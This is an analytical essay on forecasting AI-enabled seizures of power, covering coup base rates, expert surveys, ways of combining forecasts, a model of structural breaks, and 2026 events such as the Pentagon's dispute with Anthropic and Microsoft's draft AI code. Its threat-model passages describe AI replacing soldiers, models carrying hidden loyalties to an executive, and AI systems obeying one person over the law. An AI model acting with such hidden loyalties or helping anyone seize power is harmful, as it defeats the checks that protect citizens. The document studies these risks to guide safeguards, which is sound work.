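The RAND Forecasting Initiative question about a successful coup in Africa shows how well a crowd forecasts ordinary coups. It ran from August 2024 to October 2025 and drew 838 forecasts from 95 people. Each forecast covered the six months after the day it was made.

One participant, whose reasoning appears on a page of the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024), started from Powell and Thyne's data for 1960 to 2023. They contain 1.65 successful African coups a year, which gives an 81% chance of at least one in a year under a Poisson model. The participant then halved this to get 40% for six months. That step is a mistake, because one should halve the rate and not the probability:

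$$1-e^{-1.65/2} \approx 0.56$$

Another forecaster on the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) site guessed from a chart that 30–35% of six-month periods since 2000 had seen a successful coup, then raised the figure slightly because French and other European troops had left the region. The first participant redid the calculation from 2000 and got about one coup a year. Converted correctly, that rate gives a probability of roughly 40% for six months. Starting in 2000 instead of 1960 therefore lowers the forecast from 56% to 40%, about as much as the arithmetic mistake did.

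The crowd's forecast began at 53%, stayed near 50% through the end of 2024 and fell gradually to 41% by April 2025. No successful coup occurred in any of the six-month windows that opened in that time. The forecast had fallen to 28% when the army took over in Madagascar. A constant forecast of 40% would have been closer to the outcome than the crowd's closing forecast in all eight scoring periods, partly because of a mistake.

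We can't conclude much about the crowd's skill from this, because the windows overlap and so cover only one quiet year and one coup. The forecasts also look about as good as the base rate allows, since they gave a probability near 40% to an event that happens about 40% of the time. A smaller crowd of 22 on Metaculus gave a 25% chance of a coup in Africa or Latin America by May 2025, and none happened, which is equally uninformative.

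The example does show that good forecasters rely heavily on base rates. The participant who started from 1960 noted that the vast majority of earlier forecasts on the question used only base rates. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, the most accurate forecaster in a recent tournament also describes starting with them. The habit that makes these forecasters good can't be applied to an AI-enabled seizure of power, because there is no base rate to start from.

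### Political scientists on American democracy

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, has surveyed others in their field about American democracy since 2017. It invited 9,820 academics to the first survey and received 1,571 responses (Bright Line Watch, *Our Work*, 2026). Later surveys have been smaller. In July 2026, 568 experts rated American democracy at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, up from a low of 53 in April 2025 but below the 67 recorded in November 2024 (Bright Line Watch, *A Partial Democratic Rebound?*, 2026).

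These ratings measure opinion about the present. The forecasts in the same surveys are more useful here because they have been scored against what happened. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* covers 69 bad events that experts had assessed in earlier survey waves, such as deadly violence over election results. The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, and 22% happened. In October 2024 the figures were 44% and 11%.

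Little then tried to repair the forecasts. The error measure is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0:

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 50% for everything | 0.25 |
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Median of the experts | 0.17 |
| Individual experts, corrected for pessimism | 0.14 |
| Median, corrected for pessimism | 0.10 |

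These results are impressive, with two reservations. Giving every event the overall rate of 22% would also have scored 0.17, so the uncorrected median did no better than that, although nobody knew the rate beforehand. Little also seems to have estimated the correction from the same events used to score it, which would make the scores in the last two rows look better than they should.

Specialists in American politics were less pessimistic and more accurate than other political scientists. The quarter of respondents who rated American democracy lowest did barely better than chance. Critics have long accused such surveys of bias. When Metaculus (2025) launched 39 forecasting questions with Bright Line Watch, a commenter objected that the group was basically left-wing academics listing things the Trump administration might do. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues looked for bias in 19 waves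 of ratings and didn't find it (*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*). But people can rate the present fairly and still overestimate how much will go wrong, and Little's results are evidence that they did.

The July 2026 survey included a question about something fairly close to a seizure of power. Experts gave, on average, an 8% chance that by 2032 the United States will best fit the description of a system whose leaders can't be voted out and face no real checks. Treisman's Polity and V-Dem estimates of 0.04% to 0.07% a year imply a 0.2% to 0.4% chance over six years that the country will cease to be a democracy, which is a much milder event. The experts could know about dangers that the models don't include. They could also be showing the usual pessimism, and because 8% is a mean, a minority of very worried respondents may account for much of it. Little's correction can't settle this,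 because although forecasts below 10% averaged 5% and came true 3% of the time, they concerned events like indictments.

Bright Line Watch also separated attempts from successes. Experts and other forecasters put the chance that the president suspends habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court) in 2027–2028 at 4–11%. If that happened, experts gave a 60% chance that the suspension would take effect for at least a day. A survey on AI should make the same distinction, because AI could raise the chance that an attempt succeeds without changing the chance that one is made.

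For the attempts, the survey compared the experts with three AI forecasters. AI forecasters have become very good. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by a margin so small that it could easily be chance, though a team of all 274 bots did much worse. An organiser can therefore get a competent extra opinion from AI in minutes. But Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody knows how fast this skill declines on conditional and unusual questions, and questions about AI-enabled seizures of power are both.

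### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest attempt so far to bring experts and generalists to agreement about unprecedented disasters through debate. It recruited 80 experts, on subjects such as AI, biological weapons and nuclear war, and 89 superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm.

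Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read and answered other teams' arguments. The process took about four months, and the organisers rewarded people for sharing their best arguments.

It hardly changed anyone's forecast. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and about 2%. The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about most other dangers, but the gap was especially wide for AI.

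Compared with the reef study, this result is discouraging for anyone planning to use IDEA. Discussion helps when a participant can point out a measurement that others have missed and they can check it. Here the participants disagreed about how to reason from very little evidence, and none of them would live to see most of their answers checked. A panel on AI-enabled seizures of power should probably expect the same, and its organisers should plan to publish two clusters of answers if that is what they get.

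In 2025 the institute scored the short-range questions whose deadlines had passed. On average, the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. An AI did reach it. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. But people's accuracy on the short-range questions had no clear relation to how worried they were about the long-range ones, so we can't use the scores to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

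### Who underestimated AI

The same pattern has continued. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach \$90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that by July.

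Forecasts that are better than others can still be far off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution found by AI to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

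Many of these forecasts missed because AI progress sped up in 2024 and forecasters weren't sure the faster trend would last. A dozen wrong forecasts may therefore reflect a single misjudgement. Even so, the superforecasters erred in the same direction in both 2022 and 2025. When a forecast depends on when AI will be able to do the work of soldiers, officials or hackers, I would give AI experts perhaps three times the weight of superforecasters, and I suspect the resulting date would still be too late.

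How superforecasters and AI experts are weighted has a modest effect on the final number. If superforecasters give the capability a 30% chance by 2036 and AI experts give it 60%, the average is 45% with equal weights and 52.5% with three-to-one weights favoring the AI experts. The chance of a seizure given the capability matters far more, because people can easily differ on it by a factor of 20.

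Todd's scoring is very little help in judging that second number, because someone who forecasts AI benchmarks well may still be wrong about how military officers will behave. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. So far, then, forecasts of how society would respond have held up better than forecasts of the technology. The superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitics, which is a reason to listen to them about presidents and armies. But the questions they answered looked only a year or so ahead and had plenty of precedents. Also, forecasters who can't believe that machines will soon replace a garrison won't think hard about what would follow if they did.

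### What recent surveys have asked

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a panel directly for the probability of an AI-enabled seizure of power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* (2026) lists respondents' main concerns, including democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them, but a list of concerns can't be turned into a probability.

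The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is the closest thing to a structured expert forecast of AI-enabled seizures of power. It surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. The eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expects about as many authoritarian states among the ten largest economies as there are now.

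If each of the eight countries independently faced Treisman's annual risk of 0.04% to 0.07%, the chance of two or more breakdowns by 2040 would be 0.1% to 0.3%. The experts' figure is around a hundred times higher. India is poorer than the country Treisman's numbers describe, and one breakdown could well encourage another, but these factors can't plausibly explain the whole difference. Either the experts believe that rapid AI progress would break the historical link between wealth and democratic survival, or they share the pessimism of Bright Line Watch's respondents, or perhaps both.

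The 25% also covers a different event. A democracy can become authoritarian over ten years under an elected party with millions of supporters, and AI doesn't have to be the reason. But an AI-enabled seizure of power in a single country wouldn't count. So the figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the probability of such a seizure, though it shows that the median AI expert doesn't regard large democracies as safe.

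### Combining four answers

Suppose an organiser has done all this and four experts still give 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 30%. The mean is 10.3% and the median is 5.5%. A third method converts each probability $p_i$ to odds, takes the geometric mean and converts back:

$$o = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

This gives 2.6%. The panel hasn't changed, and the highest answer is four times the lowest.

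The mean is the right summary if one of the four experts understands the situation and the organiser has no idea which. There is then a one-in-four chance that the true risk is 30%, which alone contributes 7.5 percentage points. The other three experts' confidence is no reason to discount that contribution. The drawback is that the mean depends very little on how low the low answers are. It would barely change if the first expert said one in a billion.

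The median limits the effect of a single extreme answer, and the Bright Line Watch results are some evidence in its favour. With four people, however, it depends only on the middle two answers and how one averages them. If those answers are 1% and 10%, the midpoint is 5.5% on an ordinary scale but 3.2% on a log-odds scale.

The geometric mean of odds treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as about as large as the step from 1% to 10%, which fits the way evidence multiplies the odds. It also gives the same result whether the experts update before their forecasts are combined or the organiser updates the combined forecast. If news should multiply everyone's odds by ten, the geometric method gives 21% either way, while the ordinary mean gives 36% if the experts update first and 53% if the organiser updates the average. Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that, on ordinary geopolitical questions,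 taking the geometric mean of odds and then pushing the result further from 50% beat the simpler methods they compared.

Its weakness is that one person can sink the forecast. These are the results if one expert changes their answer:

| Method | Original | 0.1% becomes one in 1.8 million | 30% becomes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.3% | 10.3% | 25.3% |
| Median | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.6% | 0.4% | 5.3% |

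If one expert answers zero, the panel's combined estimate would also be zero. Experts do give answers close to zero. In 2020, Przeworski put the chance of a refusal to respect an American election result at one in 1.8 million.

How to combine the experts' forecasts should depend on why they disagree. If they agree on how a seizure would work but differ because small probabilities are hard to estimate, the geometric mean of odds makes sense. If they disagree about whether AI can replace a plotter's accomplices at all, the geometric mean combines two incompatible views into one that none of them holds, so I'd use the arithmetic mean of their probabilities. Most panels on this subject will probably disagree mainly for the second reason.

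The choice of experts can affect the result more than the formula used to combine their answers. If three more coup scholars join the panel and all say 0.1%, the mean falls to 5.9%, the geometric mean of odds to 0.6% and the median to 0.1%. The new members may have read the same books as the first scholar and contributed no new evidence. An organiser can reduce this effect by combining the answers within each school of thought first, then across schools, and by choosing the schools and the formula before anyone answers.

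## Combining the estimates and revising them

A forecaster who has questioned experts and studied the coup records will probably have two estimates that are far apart, one based on the assumption that seizing power still takes many people's cooperation and the other on the assumption that AI has removed that need. A simple average implies a 50% chance that AI has removed it, so it is better to estimate that chance directly and use it as the weight on the second estimate.

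### A weighted average

Take one country and one window. Let $h$ be the chance of an illegal seizure of power if there is no structural break, and $m$ the chance if a break occurs during the window. A break here means that AI becomes able to replace the people whose refusal used to stop takeovers. If $w$ is the probability of a break within the window, then

$$p = (1-w)h + wm$$

Suppose $m$ is 10% and $h$ is 1% over 30 years, the value Jeffreys' prior gives for 1,500 country-years without a coup. The forecast is then 1.9% if $w$ is 0.1, 5.5% if $w$ is 0.5 and 9.1% if $w$ is 0.9.

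Starting from the middle case, this is how far the forecast moves when a forecaster changes one input and leaves the others alone:

| Input | Range | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ | 0.5% to 2% | 5.3% to 6.0% |
| $w$ | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.9% to 9.1% |
| $m$ | 2% to 40% | 1.5% to 20.5% |

Coup data mainly help estimate $h$, which hardly matters here. Failed attempts in old democracies roughly indicate how many people might try to seize power after a break, but not how many would succeed. Coup data don't help estimate $w$ at all.

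When two forecasters disagree, they can swap inputs to find out why. Suppose both accept an $h$ of 1%, but the first has a $w$ of 0.2 and an $m$ of 3%, for a forecast of 1.4%, while the second has a $w$ of 0.8 and an $m$ of 20%, for a forecast of 16.2%. If the first uses the second's $w$, the forecast rises to 2.6%. Using the second's $m$ instead raises it to 4.8%, so it makes sense for them to discuss $m$ first.

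Davidson's 10% over 30 years is an estimate of $p$, though it could easily be mistaken for $m$. It already allows for the possibility that AI never becomes powerful enough, so multiplying it by $w$ would discount it for that possibility twice. If Davidson's 2% without AI is $h$ and the 10% covers every kind of seizure, $m$ is 12% when $w$ is 0.8 and 18% when $w$ is 0.5.

The formula also counts ordinary coups and self-coups that would have succeeded without AI. If AI doesn't prevent any of those, the AI-enabled part is roughly $w(m-h)$, or 4.5 percentage points of the 5.5% in the middle case. That estimate may be slightly low, because a plotter could use AI to deceive an army before AI can replace one.

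### Choosing $w$ for a country and a window

The probability of a break should be higher for consolidated democracies than for fragile states, because most of these democracies are rich and likely to automate their forces and ministries earlier.

But a fragile state's $w$ isn't zero, because a small army is cheap to replace with machines and a foreign power could supply them. Cognitive Revolution's notes on the Davidson interview mention another route, in which a country with advanced AI gives a chosen politician abroad exclusive access to it. That politician wouldn't need an AI industry at home.

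An error in $w$ also matters less for a fragile state. A country with a 2% annual risk of a successful seizure has a 45% chance of one within 30 years. If a break would raise this chance to 50%, increasing $w$ from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the forecast from 46% to 50%. The same change in $w$ multiplies the forecast for the democracy in the example by almost five.

A longer window gives a break more time to occur, so $w$ should grow with it. $m$ usually grows too, because an early break leaves plotters more years to act. Suppose, with invented rates, that a break has a 3% chance of occurring in each year it hasn't yet happened, and that the risk of a seizure is 0.033% a year before it and 1% a year afterwards:

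| Window | $w$ | $m$ | $h$ | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 14% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 10 years | 26% | 5.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 30 years | 59% | 15.5% | 1.0% | 9.6% |

The 30-year forecast is almost 20 times as high as the five-year one, so dividing it by six overstates the near-term risk, unless you expect a break soon. The 30-year forecast depends just as much on how long the danger lasts. If it lasts only four years after a break, as Davidson thinks likely, the forecast drops to about 3%.

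### Observations that should change the forecast

Four things are worth tracking:

| Observation | Effect on $w$ | Effect on $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| More of the armed force can act without human consent | Raises it | Raises it if one person commands the machines |
| The top AI project's lead grows | Raises it | Raises it |
| The government comes to depend on a single AI supplier | Little | Raises it for a company plot, unclear for a president |
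| AI systems put one person's orders above the law | Little | Raises it a lot |

For the armed forces, a forecaster should count the units that could hold the capital and have no human crew, rather than the total number of robots. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Davidson describes a "phase shift" that comes only when machines replace soldiers completely. A force going from 10% to 20% automated therefore matters less than a unit able to hold the capital losing its last human crew.

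A project's lead matters because rivals a few months behind might detect a plot or match whatever the plotter is using. Davidson thinks the most important thing to watch is how good AI is at AI research, since automating that research could speed up progress in hacking, strategy and weapons at once. But public benchmarks measure only the models a company has chosen to expose to testing, so an outsider could miss a growing lead. A small gap on a leaderboard should therefore lower the forecast only slightly.

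The last two rows are harder to interpret, and events in 2026 show why.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two because it considered Claude unsafe for either use.

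On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that they would never hold a veto over it, and he set a deadline of 27 February. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, which allows the government to exclude it from defence contracts.

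Two courts reached opposite conclusions about this under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

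The appeals judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The majority thought a company's ability to restrict how its product works was enough, whatever its reasons. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, describes Judge Karen Henderson's dissent, in which she argued that Congress was targeting deception and subversion. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

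All this should arguably raise $m$, because fewer suppliers will refuse a government that can punish them for refusing. Anthropic made a similar point to the appeals court, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. And although "all lawful uses" formally excludes a coup, the government would probably decide what is lawful during the first few hours of a constitutional crisis.

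But Anthropic did refuse, at a cost it estimates in the billions of dollars, and one court sided with it. The restrictions were also only contractual. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used its models, so deleting them would not by itself have changed how the models behaved. The dispute also wasn't about making AI obey the president personally. And if suppliers have less control over military AI, a company executive has less chance of using it to seize power. The appeals ruling may therefore raise $m$ for a president and lower it for an executive.

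Hegseth's remark about other vendors also complicates the advice to buy military AI from several suppliers. Using several suppliers makes a hidden loyalty in one company's models less dangerous, but it lets a president replace any company that objects. It protects against both dangers only if each supplier's system can block the others, or if the law sets the same limits for all of them.

A forecaster can use evidence this mixed to make a small revision. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI systems in the armed forces will put the president's orders above the law. After a break, a seizure has a 25% chance with such systems and a 6.25% chance without them, which makes $m$ 10%. Suppose also that a dispute like this one is 1.5 times as likely in a country heading towards such obedience. The dispute then raises the odds of that obedience from 0.25 to 0.375, and its probability from 20% to 27%.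 That raises $m$ to 11.4%, and with $w$ at 0.5 the overall forecast goes from 5.5% to 6.2%. Doubling the forecast because of the dispute would treat it as much stronger evidence than it is.

### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct for its AI models. The code is meant to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence and will guide the company's model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). THE Journal reported that month that the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

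A rule of this kind probably reduces the risk that AI itself takes over. Its effect on the risk of AI-enabled seizures depends on which humans are in control. Requiring a model always to defer to an authorised person protects against the model's errors of judgement but not against that person's, and in a self-coup the authorised person is the plotter. A forecaster should therefore check what a code requires when someone with legitimate authority gives an unlawful order, and lower $m$ if the model must refuse and tell other officials, or raise it if the model must simply obey the most senior user.

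Microsoft released the draft for public consultation, so the final text may differ. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the code binds Microsoft's own models but not the other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, which a ministry might well be using. Even a finished code states only what a company intends. Tests of how the trained models respond to unlawful orders would be much better evidence, and until someone publishes them, the draft should barely change the forecast.

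### Judging a forecast that may never resolve

Whether the chance of a seizure of power over 30 years is 5.5% or 0.5%, there will most likely be none, so the outcome probably won't show which forecast was better. Someone choosing between forecasters now needs another way to compare them.

One option is to score forecasters on indicators that resolve sooner. They could estimate the probability that, by the end of 2028, the US Army will field an armed unit whose machines choose targets without a person's approval, or that at least half of the Pentagon's AI spending will go to one supplier. The organiser would then score the answers by mean squared error. However, skill on these questions may not carry over to long-range ones. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, short-range accuracy did not show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

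It helps to ask forecasters in advance how each indicator would change their long-range number. Suppose someone at 5.5% gives an indicator a 30% chance of appearing and says they would then move to 12%. They must also be willing to drop to about 2.7% if it doesn't appear, since

$$0.3 \times 12\% + 0.7 \times 2.7\% \approx 5.5\%$$

Many people who name alarming signs have never considered how much less worried they should be if those signs don't appear. If a forecaster says in advance how they would revise their estimate, an organiser can check whether they did so once the indicator resolves.

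That is one example of a coherence check, which tests whether a person's probabilities can all be true together. In simpler checks, the probability of a seizure of power in the United States can't exceed the probability of one in at least one of the eight largest democracies, and a ten-year forecast can't exceed a 30-year one. In 2013, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues found that giving more weight to people whose answers were more coherent made a group's combined judgements more accurate, but they tested this on questions with known answers. Coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong. A forecaster who gives every seizure of power a probability of zero passes every check, as does one whose probabilities are consistently ten times too high.

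Another approach is reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021. Two groups of experts work separately on the same question, and each person's score depends on how closely they predict the other group's median forecast. If nobody can guess the other group's peculiar errors, the best strategy is to work out the answer that careful people would reach from the evidence. When they tested the method on questions whose outcomes became known, the forecasts were about as accurate as those made under ordinary scoring.

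Its drawback is that it rewards agreement even when both groups are wrong. An employee who knows that their chief executive can secretly rewrite a model's instructions might privately estimate 15%, but if they expect the other group to say 3%, they will score best by answering 3%. The groups might also settle on a number such as Davidson's 10% because it is well known, however rough it is.

These methods can help identify forecasters to ignore, such as those whose probabilities contradict one another or who are repeatedly wrong about indicators they chose themselves, but none can show that a forecast of an AI-enabled seizure is right. An organiser using all three should collect honest long-range forecasts separately from rewarded ones, so that the employee can report 15%.

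### Reporting a range

A single number hides the assumptions that produced it, and a bare range is nearly as bad. A reader needs to see each input and where it came from, as in this invented example:

The chance of an illegal seizure of power in the United States within 30 years is about 5.5%, with a range of 1% to 15%. This assumes a 1% risk if there is no structural break (0.5–2%), based on coup records. It also assumes a 50% chance of a break (30–70%), based on estimates from AI experts, and a 10% risk if one occurs (3–20%), based on estimates from coup scholars and a veto-player model. About four fifths of the 5.5% comes from seizures that would depend on AI.

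The ends of the range come from setting all three inputs low or all three high. The forecaster should tell readers that the range is not a 90% interval, because many will assume it is. The report should also give its date and list the observations that would change the forecast.

Whether the width of the range matters depends on the decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $C$ and removes a fraction $e$ of the risk, and a seizure of power would do damage worth $L$. The safeguard is worth buying if

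$$p > \frac{C}{eL}$$

Putting a price on the loss of a democracy is uncomfortable, but every budget does so implicitly. With an invented $L$ of \$10 trillion and safeguards that each remove a tenth of the risk, the thresholds are:

| Cost of the safeguard | Worth buying if the risk exceeds | Decision with a range of 1–15% |
|---|---|---|
| \$1 billion | 0.1% | Buy it |
| \$100 billion | 10% | Depends on the forecast |
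| \$1 trillion | 100% | Don't buy it |

Auditing military AI for hidden loyalties might belong in the first row. A sceptic whose estimate is 1% and a pessimist whose estimate is 15% should both fund it, even if they still disagree about $m$. Delaying the automation of the whole army might belong in the second row, where a better forecast is worth paying for. An official with a limited research budget should find out which decisions fall in that row before commissioning another expert panel.

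### Whether to act on weak estimates

The best argument for acting early is that better evidence may arrive too late. A successful AI-enabled seizure would be the most informative observation, but whoever carried it out could then dismiss the people responsible for responding. Safeguards also take time to put in place. For example, a rule that two officials must approve certain orders has to be written into procurement contracts and software years before the machines reach their units.

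Agreement on precautions may also be easier to get now than later. Davidson argues in the Cognitive Revolution interview that nearly everyone has an interest in preventing a coup while no small group has complete control, because they can still keep one another in check. That interest will weaken for anyone who comes to think they would probably win. Some precautions would be worthwhile even if nobody ever attempted a seizure. For example, an audit that checks an AI system for hidden loyalty to a chief executive could also find tampering by a foreign government.

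On the other hand, most warnings would be false alarms, as they are with ordinary coup models. If attempts occur in 0.13% of country-years, and a monitoring system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 5% of country-years without an attempt, about 2% of its alarms will be correct. Governments would soon learn to ignore the system, or would investigate dozens of loyal officers for every plotter.

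Alarming forecasts can also lead to expensive mistakes. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful, but the United States still went on to build a thousand Minuteman missiles. Publishing a high forecast of a coup might also make one more likely. Rivals who expect each other to seize power have a reason to move first, and soldiers who think the government is about to fall are more willing to join the plotters.

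The most serious objection is that leaders can use the danger of a coup to justify taking power. Yoon said he was declaring martial law to protect South Korea's constitutional order from anti-state forces. After the failed Turkish coup of 2016, the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, and a referendum held under the state of emergency greatly expanded the president's powers. The Turkish coup attempt was real, so better forecasting would not have removed the pretext.

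AI companies are an obvious target for such claims. A president could announce that a chief executive was planning an AI-enabled coup and take control of the company's models to prevent it. Courts might not stop this quickly. In the Anthropic case, Judge Lin called the government's argument an "empty invocation of national security", but the appeals judges deferred more to the government on national security.

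These objections are much stronger against some safeguards than others. Requiring a second official to approve orders to armed machines limits every president, including the one who introduces the rule, and does little harm if the forecast was far too high. Putting a company's AI under the president's sole command removes one possible plotter but gives another, the president, the means to seize power. Even an official who believes the 15% forecast should reject that arrangement, because it would raise $m$.
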